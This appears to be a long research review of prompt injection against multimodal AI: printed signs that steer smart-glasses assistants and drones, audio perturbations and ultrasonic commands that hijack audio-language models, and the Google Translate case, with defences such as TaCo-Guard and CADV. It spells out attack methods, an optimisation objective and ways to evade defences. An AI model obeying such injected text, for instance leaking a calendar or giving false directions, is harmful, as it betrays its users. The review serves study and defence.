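| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% | 8% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% | 92% | 31% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% | 54% | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 31% | 69% | 0% | 12% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

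Averaging explains part of the difference. The figures for distance, light and angle combine all six scenarios, and the scenarios in which the text rarely works lower them. But that doesn't account for the 60%, because even the combined figures reach 66.7% at 1 metre and 78.6% for text at the top right. Qwen3-VL-235B averages 67% over the six scenarios in the table and 59.5% over the three distances up to 2 metres. The abstract's number may come from the second average, but Li and colleagues don't explain it.

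The rates for individual scenarios are more useful than an average, because a wearer at the top of a staircase is in only one of the six scenarios, but they are uncertain. Nearly all are multiples of 1/26, so a rate of 100% probably means 26 successes in 26 photographs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 87%. The high rates are also not typical, and in 24 of the 72 combinations of model and scenario the success rate was zero.

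No model resisted the printed text in every scenario. The text had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in four scenarios, but the model gave the wrong answer about stairs in 62% of the photographs. The text about stairs misled Gemini 2.5 Flash in 88% of cases and never misled Gemini 3 Flash, but the newer model did worse than the older one on navigation, bias, framing and toxic content.

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more vulnerable. This holds within the Qwen family, where the 235-billion-parameter model was more vulnerable than the 30-billion one, and the 72-billion model more than the 7-billion one. It is hard to check across companies because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of these models. A plausible explanation is that a model has to read the text before it can follow it, and small models often read text poorly. If so, small models would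 lose their resistance as their reading improved.

Results can differ more between studies than between models. Ling and colleagues mounted a camera on a ground vehicle and report a 95% success rate against GPT-4o in navigation, while Li and colleagues measured zero. In Ling's test, the text addressed the assistant by name, and the attack succeeded if a particular word appeared in the reply. Li's attack succeeded only if the assistant gave a plausible wrong direction without mentioning the notice, which is much harder to achieve. A plausible wrong direction would also do more harm, because a blind wearer who asks about the exit and hears only "No" will probably ask again.

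### Text the wearer can't read or see

Li and colleagues also tried two ways of hiding the text from the wearer. They wrote some notices in Chinese or German, which a wearer who doesn't know the language will probably take for an ordinary foreign sign. They printed others in fluorescent ink that is invisible in normal light and appears under an ultraviolet lamp.

They say the models remain vulnerable to both, but give no separate success rates and report no test of whether wearers notice the text. Fluorescent ink gives off visible light under ultraviolet light, so a sighted person looking at the sign while the lamp is on can see the words too. Its main advantage is that the attacker can switch the text on for a few seconds and then leave an apparently blank sheet behind.

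Research on robots provides a little more evidence on foreign languages. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed GPT-4o a street scene in which pedestrians were crossing in front of a car. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English each made the model choose a left turn. These are single examples, but the finding is unsurprising, since companies train such models to read many languages and travellers buy translation glasses for this ability.

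### The assistant in Ray-Ban Meta glasses

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks on headset apps are covered in the previous section, did test a finished product. They wore Ray-Ban Meta glasses and asked the built-in assistant about scenes they had prepared.

Zhang and colleagues began with food packets and stickers. When they asked how many calories they were looking at, the assistant named Keebler pecan shortbread with about 170 calories in one case and Chips Ahoy! chocolate chip cookies with about 200 in the other. They mark the second answer as unsafe. The 30-calorie difference hardly matters, but a wrong product name could matter a good deal to somebody with a nut allergy, since the shortbread contains pecans. The sticker works here as a false label, not as an instruction to the model.

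Text on a computer screen did change the assistant's task. When the screen showed an instruction to stop describing the image, the assistant replied that it couldn't describe the screen but could say "hello". Another text made it announce a 10% discount at Sephora, a cosmetics chain. GPT-4o, running in QuestCameraKit on a headset, gave the same advertisement when it received the same picture. A shop could profit from this kind of attack by displaying such a text in its window, so that the glasses advertise to people who only asked what they were looking at.

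The last two scenes contained no attack. In one, the wearer looked at dirty dishes with a mobile phone among them and asked how to clean what was in front of them. The assistant gave the same instructions, with soap and warm water, as it had for the dishes alone. In the other, a bowl with a metal spoon in it stood in a microwave, and the assistant recommended heating the food for one to two minutes, although the bowl contained no food. GPT-4o also missed the phone, but it warned the user to take out any metal objects before microwaving.

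Zhang and colleagues suggest that the glasses did worse because Meta's Llama 4 models, which they say the assistant used, were weaker than OpenAI's. That is possible, but the result for one spoon is not much evidence, and they publish only one answer for each scene. In later tests of six AI camera glasses, the Dutch regulator also recorded dangerous advice when there was no attacker.

These hazards also make attacks harder to measure. If an assistant sometimes overlooks a spoon or a staircase without any interference, researchers need to count those failures before they can tell how many more the printed text caused.

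### Signs that steer a robot

Burbano and colleagues placed a small robotic vehicle in front of another one, so that the right command was to stop, and photographed the scene with and without a printed sign telling the vehicle to proceed. GPT-4o gave the wrong command in 4.28% of trials without a sign, 87.76% with the sign on the other vehicle, and 92.50% with the sign at the side of the path. For InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller open model, the rates were 17.40% without a sign, 54.29% with it on the other vehicle, and 42.14% with it at the side of the path.

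In its explanation for one answer, GPT-4o correctly identified the other vehicle and the risk of a collision, but still concluded from the sign that it was safe to move forward.

A language model proposed phrases for these signs and learned from the target's refusals, and an optimisation procedure then chose the phrase and the sign's colours together. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 6.3% of cases with optimised colours and poorly chosen words, in 25.5% with chosen words in plain colours, and in 72.75% with both optimised. Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker can query the model and knows its system prompt. An attacker who tapes up a notice for passing wearers would probably know less.

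In a further simulation of the whole flight, the drone always chose the clear roof when there was no sign. When the debris-strewn roof carried a sign declaring it safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs. No person reviewed the model's answer before the drone acted on it. A person wearing smart glasses decides whether to follow the model's advice, and a sighted wearer may notice that it makes no sense. The high rates for robots are therefore better evidence of what these models will output than of how many people would follow the advice.

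### Tests on newer models

Gemini 3 Flash is the newest model in Li's experiments, and several others were already old when the paper appeared. No published study seems to have tested the flagship models of autumn 2026 with printed signs.

*Render Before Reading* (2026) comes closest to this case, although it tests a defence. Its method, Pictionary, converts text from an untrusted source into an image before the model receives it, on the theory that the model is less likely to follow instructions in an image. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reduced the success rate of a set of fixed injections from 98.2% to 55.4% on one benchmark and from 83.1% to 41.5% on another.

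The remaining numbers are discouraging for smart glasses, because an attacker has to rely on words in a picture anyway, and a much newer model than GPT-4o still followed them about half the time. The images had black letters on a white background, which is ideal for reading, so a crumpled notice on a dark staircase would probably succeed less often.

Some developers could decide to run text recognition on the picture first and pass the model a transcript of every sign. If attacks work better through typed text than through images, as they did in this comparison, that would make attacks easier. Typed text can also divert even a simple product like a translator, as when Google Translate answered text instead of translating it.

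### Blurring suspicious text

Li and colleagues built a defence called TaCo-Guard, which processes the picture before it reaches the model. Optical character recognition (OCR) finds the text in the picture. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then scores each piece of text from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a hostile instruction. TaCo-Guard blurs every piece that scores above 0.7 and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

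This sharply reduced the attack success rates. For Gemini 2.5 Flash in the refusal scenario, the rate fell from 100% to 3.8%, which would be one photograph if the test used 26. For Qwen3-VL-235B, it fell from 100% to between 11.5% and 15.3% in the refusal, navigation and safety scenarios. The highest remaining rate was 23%, for Claude Sonnet 4 in the safety scenario. This kind of defence also works with any model, including those that developers can reach only over the internet.

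How much TaCo-Guard disrupts ordinary use is much less clear. Li and colleagues say the disruption is limited because TaCo-Guard blurs selectively, but they publish no measurement of it, such as the share of genuine signs blurred or the model's accuracy on scenes without an attack. This matters because many genuine signs are instructions, such as "Keep left", "Do not enter" and "Use other door", and a scorer that looks for instructions could easily rate them as suspicious. A blind wearer might then miss a warning they needed, without knowing that there had been one.

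An attacker who knows about the defence could try to evade it in several ways. The text could state a falsehood instead of giving an order, so that it reads like any other sign. It could use a language or typeface that the OCR program handles badly and the larger model reads well. Or it could address the scorer, which is also a language model and has to read the attacker's words to judge them. Li and colleagues describe their defences as prototypes and say that more varied attacks still need testing.

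They also propose a defence inside the model. The model's visual encoder turns both the original picture and the version blurred by TaCo-Guard into numbers. Where the difference between the two sets is unusually large, the defence moves the original's numbers towards those of the blurred version. They hope this weakens the hostile text while keeping more useful detail than blurring does.

The published results don't show such an advantage. On navigation, the success rate fell from 34.6% to 7.6% with Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and from 3.8% to 0% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same as with blurring alone. The Qwen drop probably reflects a single photograph. Because the method takes the blurred picture as its reference, it should also inherit most of TaCo-Guard's mistakes. If the scorer misses a hostile notice, the original and blurred pictures are the same at that spot, so there is no difference to correct.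 The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company using another company's model usually lacks. The main argument for it is that it keeps useful detail, but nobody has measured whether it does.

*QuISE* instead edits text in the picture that is irrelevant to the user's question. This seems well suited to a stray advertisement that interrupts a description of the street. It looks less promising against the notices in *Devil in the Lens*, which were chosen because they relate to questions a wearer is likely to ask.

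### Why an assistant can't ignore every sign

Reading text is one of the main reasons to wear smart glasses, especially for people who can't see well. A developer could avoid all this scoring by telling the model to disregard any text in the picture, as earlier defences often did, but the assistant then couldn't find the exit by its sign, read out a menu or tell two medicine boxes apart.

Ignoring text can also be dangerous. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car whose camera sees the words "turn right". The sign may direct traffic around a roadblock, it may belong to a car park unrelated to the journey, or an attacker may have put it there to send the car off a cliff. Ignoring every such sign would protect the car from the attacker but make it drive into the roadblock.

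Chang and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on image editing and on household tasks for robots. Each test paired a user's instruction with conflicting text in the scene, either a helpful warning or a misleading order. The models read the text well, but it often influenced fewer than 10% of their plans. It had more influence on models with better spatial perception, but these models followed misleading text more readily than helpful text. Six existing defences made the models much less useful because they also suppressed the helpful warnings.

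Their own defence uses separate agents to describe the scene and to decide what to do, and weighs whether a text deserves trust in that setting. They report that it preserved more than 95% of the helpful texts and let only about 3% of the misleading ones succeed. These are the best figures for both goals together, though the same team designed the tests. Any method that relies on the picture alone must also fail in some cases. For example, one of the helpful texts in the study says that a microwave is out of use, but anybody can print that sentence, and a photograph rarely shows whether a microwave works.

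Checking who wrote a sign would settle such cases, but Burbano and colleagues point out that this only works where the system can recognize everyone whose instructions it should follow, such as the members of a household. On a street, the person holding up a sign may be a road worker the system has never encountered but should obey.

### Exam papers that ask for a refusal

The same mechanism could serve someone who doesn't want a page photographed. *SEOYUN* (Kwon, 2026) proposes exam papers that make an AI assistant refuse to help. Korean newspapers have reported attempts to cheat with AI glasses in national qualification and language exams. In this case the wearer is the adversary, and the exam board is the third party that places text in the scene, such as a request in the margin that automated systems not supply answers.

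Kwon reports no results. The project has collected 88 candidate questions in Korean, mathematics and English and prepared the software for a trial, but no model has answered the questions yet. So far, the paper analyzes how to run the trial and what such a notice could achieve.

One natural idea is to print the notice so small that candidates don't see it and the camera does. Kwon compares the finest detail that an eye and a camera can pick up on a page 350 mm away. Normal sight resolves an angle of about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree, which gives

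350 mm × tan(1/60°) ≈ 0.10 mm

For the camera, Kwon assumes a horizontal field of view of 100 degrees and 4,032 pixels across the picture. Each pixel then covers

2 × 350 mm × tan(50°) / 4,032 ≈ 0.21 mm

The eye picks up detail about twice as fine as this camera does. Software often shrinks the picture before sending it to the model. If the picture is reduced to 1,536 pixels across, each pixel covers 0.54 mm, and the eye picks up detail more than five times as fine.

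The smallest letters that a person with normal sight can read on an eye chart are five arcminutes tall, or about half a millimetre at this distance. Such a letter would be two or three pixels high in the full picture and about one pixel high in the smaller one, which is too small to read. Tiny print is therefore not an obvious way for exam boards or attackers to show the camera text that people can't read. This agrees with Ling's experiment, in which volunteers could still read text that several models no longer could. Kwon presents the calculation as an illustration, since a zoom lens, a shorter distance or a candidate with poor eyesight would change the result.

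A candidate can also get around a visible notice by cropping it out or reading the question aloud to the assistant. Kwon would measure how often the model gives the correct answer rather than how often it refuses, because a model may decline to help and still give the answer in the same reply. If the notice is an extra answer option, the trial also needs a version with a harmless extra option, to show that any effect comes from the notice's request and not from the longer list.

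*Devil in the Lens* reports that text in the scene made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B refuse in every photograph but Gemini 3 Flash in only 4% of them, which suggests that a candidate could choose a model that the exam board's notice would rarely stop. Any company that made its assistant better at resisting hostile signs would also weaken the notice. Kwon instead proposes an authenticated marker that participating companies agree to honour during a registered exam, with exceptions for accessibility. The marker would not bind a model that the candidate runs independently, and copying it onto another document could block legitimate help with that document.

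## Instructions hidden in sound

A microphone picks up sound from every direction, while a camera captures a poster only when pointed at it. The simplest attack is to say a command aloud. Attackers can also disguise the command so that people nearby don't understand or hear it, or alter an ordinary recording so that it changes a model's behaviour without containing a spoken command. An accident in 2025 showed that smart glasses can obey other people's voices, but the evidence on hidden instructions comes from phones and standalone tests of models.

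### A command over the loudspeakers

At Meta's Connect conference in September 2025, the chef Jack Mancuso demonstrated Live AI, a mode in which Ray-Ban Meta glasses continuously process video and sound so that the wearer doesn't have to say "Hey Meta" before each question. The demonstration failed soon after he said "Hey Meta, start Live AI". Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, explained that the venue's loudspeakers had carried the command and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Together, the glasses overloaded the server that Meta had reserved for the demonstration (UploadVR, *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage*, 2025; TechRadar, 2025).

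One person's voice operated a roomful of other people's glasses with no technical skill, though nobody intended an attack and the command only started a session. UploadVR noted that Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri could restrict sensitive commands to a voice they recognised, and that Meta AI had no such feature at the time. Live AI may also make it easier for a bystander to give commands, because the wake phrase isn't needed once a session is running.

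The wearer can at least hear a command like this and interrupt the assistant. Hidden instructions remove that warning.

### The origin of hidden audio instructions

*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could put instructions into a picture or sound that an unsuspecting user then passes to the model. The paper demonstrated this on two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. Some attacks made the model output a particular text. Others changed its behaviour for the rest of the conversation, which the survey *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023) calls "dialog poisoning".

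These were individual examples, and the altered sounds were noticeably distorted. Much of the later work on audio dealt with jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) returned to attackers other than the user in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, and tested 13 models.

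In their threat model, a user gives an assistant a recording and a typed or spoken request, such as to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. An adversary has altered the recording beforehand but cannot see or control the request. The adversary knows the model's architecture and weights, which is realistic for open models but much less so for closed ones.

The recording might be a podcast, a participant's audio in an online meeting, or a file that an automated agent fetches from a web page. For someone wearing smart glasses, a likely case is a voice message they ask the assistant to summarise, because it could reach the model as a file without playing in the room.

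### One recording for any request

The AudioHijack attack alters a recording so that the model begins its reply with words the attacker has chosen, such as an agreement to email the user's calendar to someone. It doesn't hide a spoken order in the recording. The model's own words become part of the text it continues, so after agreeing, it tends to carry on as though the user had made the request.

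Because the attacker doesn't know the request, the altered recording has to work with many different ones. Printed signs pose the same problem, and the solution is similar. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the recording x̂ that solves

minimise E[ L( f(x̂, c), r ) ] + α · D( x̂, xₑ ) + β · max( κ − W, 0 )

c is a request from a set of examples, r is the reply the attacker wants, and L measures how far the model's reply f(x̂, c) is from r. E is the average over the example requests. The second term keeps x̂ close to xₑ, the original recording with some ordinary echo. Attention is the weight a model gives to each earlier part of its input when it computes the next word. W is the share of attention that falls on the recording, and the last term penalises the attack if W drops below κ. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

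Chen and colleagues added the attention term after noticing that in successful attacks the model gave more weight to the altered recording, while in failed ones the user's request drew its attention away. They also tested the effect of averaging on Voxtral Mini, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. Recordings optimised for a single request succeeded in 18% to 65% of tests with new requests, depending on the attacker's goal and whether the optimisation included the attention term. Recordings optimised for many requests succeeded in more than 77%.

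### What a transcript would change

An altered recording can compromise a cascaded system only if the speech recogniser transcribes it as the attacker's command. Researchers could make speech recognisers do this by 2018, but the method leaves the command in the transcript as evidence.

An audio-language model needs no transcript. The numbers it computes from the sound represent the words but also capture much else, such as tone, background noise and echo, so an attacker has more to alter.

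One result suggests that this extra material matters. SpeechGPT, an older model, converts sound into codes from a list of only 1,000, and the attack succeeded on it in 15% to 42% of trials, depending on the goal. Two other models that use codes, GLM-4-Voice and VITA-Audio, have lists of more than 16,300, and the attack worked on them about as well as on the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to its short list, which leaves less room for fine changes. A transcript discards even more of the sound, so subtle changes should be even less likely to survive transcription, but this was not tested because none of the 13 models was a cascaded system. Transcription would not block a command spoken aloud, since the recogniser writes it down like any other sentence.

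### An echo instead of a hiss

Ordinary perturbations add a faint electronic noise to a recording. AudioHijack instead reshapes the recording in short stretches so that the changes resemble the echo of a room, then restores the original loudness. Most people are used to echo in recordings, so they have little reason to suspect it.

Chen and colleagues assessed sound quality with computed measures and did not run a listening test. One measure, PESQ, predicts how listeners would rate speech on a scale that ends at about 4.5. The disguised speech scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 for the better of two older methods. The change to the recording had between about 1/1,000 and 1/700 of the recording's power.

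For AudioHijack, however, these figures compare the altered recording with a version of the original that already had echo added. They show that the altered recording resembles an ordinary recording with echo, not that it is indistinguishable from the original. Futurism's *Hackers Find That Inaudible Sounds Hidden in Podcasts or Random Videos* therefore goes too far in calling the sounds inaudible, since a listener may well hear the echo without knowing what it does.

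### Results on 13 models

An attacker could use the altered recording to make the assistant claim that it heard nothing, refuse the request, state a falsehood, pass on a phishing link, adopt a persona or misuse a tool. Average success across the models ranged from 84% to 94% for the first five goals. VITA-Audio and Llama-Omni did somewhat better than the others against the falsehood attack because they sometimes corrected themselves later in the same answer.

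These averages come from 13,000 trials of only 130 altered clips. Chen and colleagues made one clip for each of ten replies on each model and tried each clip with 100 new requests. The trials are therefore good evidence that a clip works with different requests, but weaker evidence of how often an attacker could turn an arbitrary recording into a working clip.

Three of the models could use tools, and the researchers let them search the web, download files, read a calendar and send email. The abstract's overall range of 79% to 96% matches the average success rates in these tests. The lowest success rate was for the most harmful goal, reading the calendar and emailing its contents to the attacker. This succeeded in 95% of trials with Ultravox, 83% with Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and 59% with Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

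The altered clips usually lasted 15 seconds and lost some of their effect when hidden in a longer recording. In 97% of trials with a one-minute recording, a 15-second clip made Gemma-3n, a small Google model, claim that it couldn't hear the audio. This fell to 58% with a ten-minute recording, but doubling the clip to 30 seconds raised the ten-minute figure to 89%.

### Models on sale from Microsoft and Mistral

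Chen and colleagues also sent altered recordings to three commercial models over the internet. They had created the recordings using the open versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini, and they used Voxtral Small to test whether an attack also works on a larger related model.

| Goal | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
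| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

For each goal, the researchers selected 50 trials that had already succeeded on the open models. The table therefore shows how often a working attack also worked on the commercial version, and an attacker starting from nothing would do worse. The results for Voxtral Small are still worrying because it shares its audio encoder with Voxtral Mini but has a different and much larger language model. An attacker may therefore need only a related open model to get some results.

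According to Futurism, Microsoft told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that the study had tested the model directly, while developers usually build models into applications with further protection. Mistral didn't respond. Microsoft's point is partly fair, because the researchers supplied the tools themselves and didn't attack a finished product. They also didn't test the assistants built into smart glasses.

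### From the file to the room

AudioHijack fed all of its recordings to the models as files. Disguising the attack as echo doesn't prove that it would still work when played through a loudspeaker in a room and picked up by a microphone, because a real room would add its own echo.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that used noise played aloud. They computed four seconds of noise that made Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba, output a command such as "Hey Qwen, send money to X". They played the noise on a laptop, recorded it on an iPhone 15, and gave the recording to the model.

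Noise computed only for the audio file never worked after playback. The researchers then simulated different disturbances while computing the noise. Shifts in timing and added background noise made no difference by themselves. Combining timing shifts with random gaps in the sound's frequencies raised the success rate to 70%, and using all three disturbances raised it to 100%. Telling the model in its system prompt to ignore background noise didn't help.

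The 100% means that all ten answers, generated with different random seeds, were successes, so it is weak evidence of how the attacks would work in other rooms. Sadasivan and colleagues give no distance or volume and report no listening test. Nobody was speaking during these attacks, and the model only wrote the command down. It had no tool for sending money, and the noise might well have failed to trigger a real assistant's wake-word detector.

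They also played recorded speech together with noise meant only to disrupt speech recognition. In one example, the model recognized "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" as "Peter, look at the front of this dino." A user would notice that mistake, but a live translator could pass on a less absurd one unnoticed. An attacker can also alter audio to produce a chosen mistranslation.

Simple processing often stopped the attack that made the model say "Hey Qwen". The table compares the original noise file with the iPhone recording.

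| Processing before the model | Original file | iPhone recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate changed by 20% either way | 100% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| Compression with EnCodec, a neural audio codec | 0%, or 50% at the highest quality | 0% |

None of these measurements were made on glasses or earbuds. These devices typically suppress noise and compress speech to send it to a phone, and they often combine several microphones to favour the wearer's voice. The iPhone results suggest that this processing could make an attack fail if it wasn't designed for it. But an attacker who owned the same glasses could include the glasses' processing in the simulation, just as the researchers included background noise.

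### Talking over the user

An attacker without the model's weights can play real speech that has been disguised. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) mixed disguised spoken commands with a user's request and gave the audio to 11 models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. Many of the commands opened with a phrase suggesting that the task had changed. The researchers ran 200 trials of each of ten disguises on each model, in a simulated environment that recorded which tools the model tried to use.

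| Disguise | What a person nearby would hear | Average success | With the defence CADV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultrasonic carrier | Little or nothing | 81.6% | 34.0% |
| Pulses | Short bursts of sound | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | Speech they may not understand | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Very high frequency | Little or nothing | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Dialect | Speech they may not understand | 56.2% | 18.8% |
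| Noise texture | Something like background noise | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Changed speed | Speech that is hard to follow | 42.3% | 20.4% |
| Scrambled frequencies | Distorted sound | 33.0% | 2.3% |
| Inverted frequencies | Distorted sound | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| Whisper | A whisper | 5.8% | 0.6% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most vulnerable model, with an average of 69.1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the least vulnerable at 27.0%, but it carried out only 42% of ordinary requests even without an attack, so it may just be worse at understanding requests in general.

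The models also carried out fewer of the users' requests during an attack, 25% compared with 76% without interference. A user whose request fails may suspect that something is wrong. But Gemini 3 Pro carried out the attacker's instructions in 69.1% of trials and the user's in 41.0%, which add up to more than 100%, so it must have done both in at least 10% of trials. These cases are more dangerous because the user gets what they asked for and has less reason to check.

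The ultrasonic method works because microphones distort very high frequencies, which turns an inaudible signal back into speech. Because its success depends on the microphone as well as the model, trials on a real device are more informative than the simulated rate. Liu and colleagues ran such trials on a Doubao AI smartphone with 20 volunteers from their own laboratory, who didn't know when an attack would come. The phone carried out about 60% of the inaudible commands, and few volunteers noticed them. Volunteers often noticed the pulses. With dialect and similar disguises, many heard a voice but didn't understand it. In a separate demonstration, an inaudible command made the phone's assistant share the user's live location by text message.

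This required conspicuous equipment, including a signal generator, an amplifier and an ultrasonic speaker. Other research has used near-ultrasound from ordinary devices. The University of Texas at San Antonio described attacks that play the signal in a video on a phone or laptop and can target that device's microphone or another device's.

When the attacker's loudspeaker was half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% with the loudspeaker facing the microphone to 28% with it at a right angle. Inaudible commands also weakened faster with distance than ordinary speech did. Foreign-language commands worked in 10 of 12 cases at distances from 2 to 5 metres, but there was only one case for each combination of model and distance, so this shows only that attacks at this range are possible.

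Glasses might resist hidden instructions better than a phone while the wearer is talking. Ignoring echo, a wearer whose mouth is 10 centimetres from the microphone produces about 20 times as much sound pressure there as an equally loud speaker 2 metres away. That advantage disappears when the wearer is silent and the assistant is still listening. Liu and colleagues name AI glasses among the devices that still need testing.

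### Defences for audio input

Warning the model about audio injection has done little to prevent it. Chen and colleagues added an explanation and examples of the attack to Voxtral Mini's prompt, but the attack success rate fell by less than seven percentage points for four of the six attack goals. They also asked the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request, which caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. This check almost never caught attacks that caused a false refusal, because such a refusal looks much like an ordinary one.

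A detector that looked inside the model worked better. It compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request. It found 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. When the attacker made the recording draw less of the model's attention to avoid detection, the detector found only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. Only a company with access to the model's internals can use this method.

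Liu and colleagues' defence, CADV, checks sound before it reaches the model. It separates the recording into two tracks, compares the voices, and blocks the input if the second voice differs from the first and says something meaningful. CADV had a large effect (see the table above), but ultrasonic, pulsed and foreign-language commands still succeeded in at least a quarter of trials. An attacker could also get past it by replaying or cloning the user's voice. AudioHijack would probably succeed too, because an altered song or podcast need not contain a second voice giving orders.

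CADV's false alarm rate depended heavily on the surroundings. It blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests in a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. In a live translator, it could block speech the user wants translated.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant could ask for confirmation when it detects a suspicious voice. In the calendar test, Voxtral Mini's requests for confirmation before sending email had a similar effect and didn't require detecting the attack. An attacker who can play a command can also play the word "yes", so on glasses the wearer should probably confirm by tapping the frame.

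## Google Translate answering text instead of translating it

In early 2026, people found that Google Translate sometimes followed requests in pasted text instead of translating them. Unlike a hostile sign or sound, such a request doesn't have to reach a device's camera or microphone, because users paste other people's words into the translator themselves.

### From the Gemini launch to the first reports

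Google began using its Gemini language models for text translation on 12 December 2025. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025) said this improved the translation of idioms, slang and local expressions, which older systems often translate word for word. The feature launched in the United States and India for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. Users could soon choose between an Advanced mode, which runs on Gemini, and the older Classic mode.

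By early February 2026, a Tumblr user called Argumate had posted screenshots showing that Google Translate sometimes translated a question and then answered it in brackets. The input was a question in Chinese, followed on a new line by a request in English to answer it. A correct translation would have put the question into English and left the request unchanged.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Prompt injection in Google Translate reveals base model behaviors behind task-specific fine-tuning* (2026), describes an attempt to repeat this on 7 February. Its author used Firefox on a Windows computer with a connection through Chicago. All of Argumate's tests worked again except one that asked for an opinion of Google's founders, which the model refused to give. When asked whether it was conscious, the model answered in about half of the attempts.

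The author then tried other inputs and found that the trick worked when translating from Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and French into English, and with questions on many subjects. It failed when translating from English into other languages, when the request was in French, German or Japanese, and when the request was on the same line as the question. It also failed when the request was reworded, which the author could not explain. However, the exact wording matters less than the post suggests, because one reader kept the opening words but asked for a longer version of a sentence about two people going somewhere, and received an invented account of their afternoon in a park.

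Other readers' results depended on the device and the language setting. One reader got answers only when Google Translate detected the source language automatically, but another did not need that setting. A third got answers in desktop Firefox, but got the request back as plain text when the same browser identified itself as a phone. Several people could not reproduce the fault, including one who tried both language settings on 10 February. Google may have served different models to different users, or changed something in those three days.

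The answers are poor evidence about which model was running. They described the system as a large language model from Google, but also as a teacher and as wearing trousers. When one reader asked about its hair, the output was a template with the hair colour left blank.

### Harmful output and Google's response

The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* reported that a person known as Pliny the Liberator, who specialises in getting models to break their safety rules, used the same method to obtain instructions for making drugs and malware. The report gives no success rate and doesn't say whether anyone checked the instructions, but it shows that the safety training of the model behind Google Translate could fail in the same way as its instruction to translate.

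Google had not commented by 9 February, according to Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026). Android Central's *Google Translate’s latest upgrade surprised everyone by turning into a chatbot* also found no public response. No later statement or announced fix seems to exist. Google could have fixed the fault without announcing it, which would explain the failed attempts of 10 February, but those attempts may also have failed because only some users had received the model.

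The LessWrong poster considered reporting the fault to Google's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but decided against it because Google had put prompt injection out of scope. Prompt injection is only partly out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that the AI bounty programme Google launched in October 2025 excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, but OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two kinds of injection that qualify for a reward under it. One makes Google Home unlock a door, and the other sends a summary of a victim's email to the attacker.

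The two reports are consistent if Google pays for the harm to a victim and not for the injection itself. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of 20,000 dollars for attacks that alter a victim's account or data in a flagship product. Earlier rules from Google (2023) similarly covered injections that change a victim's account without the victim noticing, but excluded false or forbidden content that users produce in their own sessions.

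Getting Google Translate to answer one's own question clearly falls under that exclusion. Text that makes it mislead someone else is harder to classify. The 2023 rules also covered injections into tools whose responses are used to make decisions that directly affect victims, and a false translation of a contract could qualify. But a false translation doesn't change an account or leak data, so it doesn't match the highest-paid categories of the 2025 programme. Nobody seems to have published Google's answer to such a report.

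### Why a translator can't discard instructions

A translation request is one of the best-known examples of prompt injection. The encyclopedia article *Prompt injection* describes a user asking GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence from English into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and output a taunt, which GPT-3 followed.

A translator has to keep a sentence addressed to AI systems, whereas a program that summarises web pages can often leave it out without losing anything the reader needs. If a German manual includes an instruction to disconnect the power, the English version must include it too, and the same applies to "Answer the question below" on a school worksheet. A filter that removes instructions would therefore ruin recipes, manuals and contracts. The translator has to understand each instruction well enough to reproduce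 it in another language, but must not carry it out.

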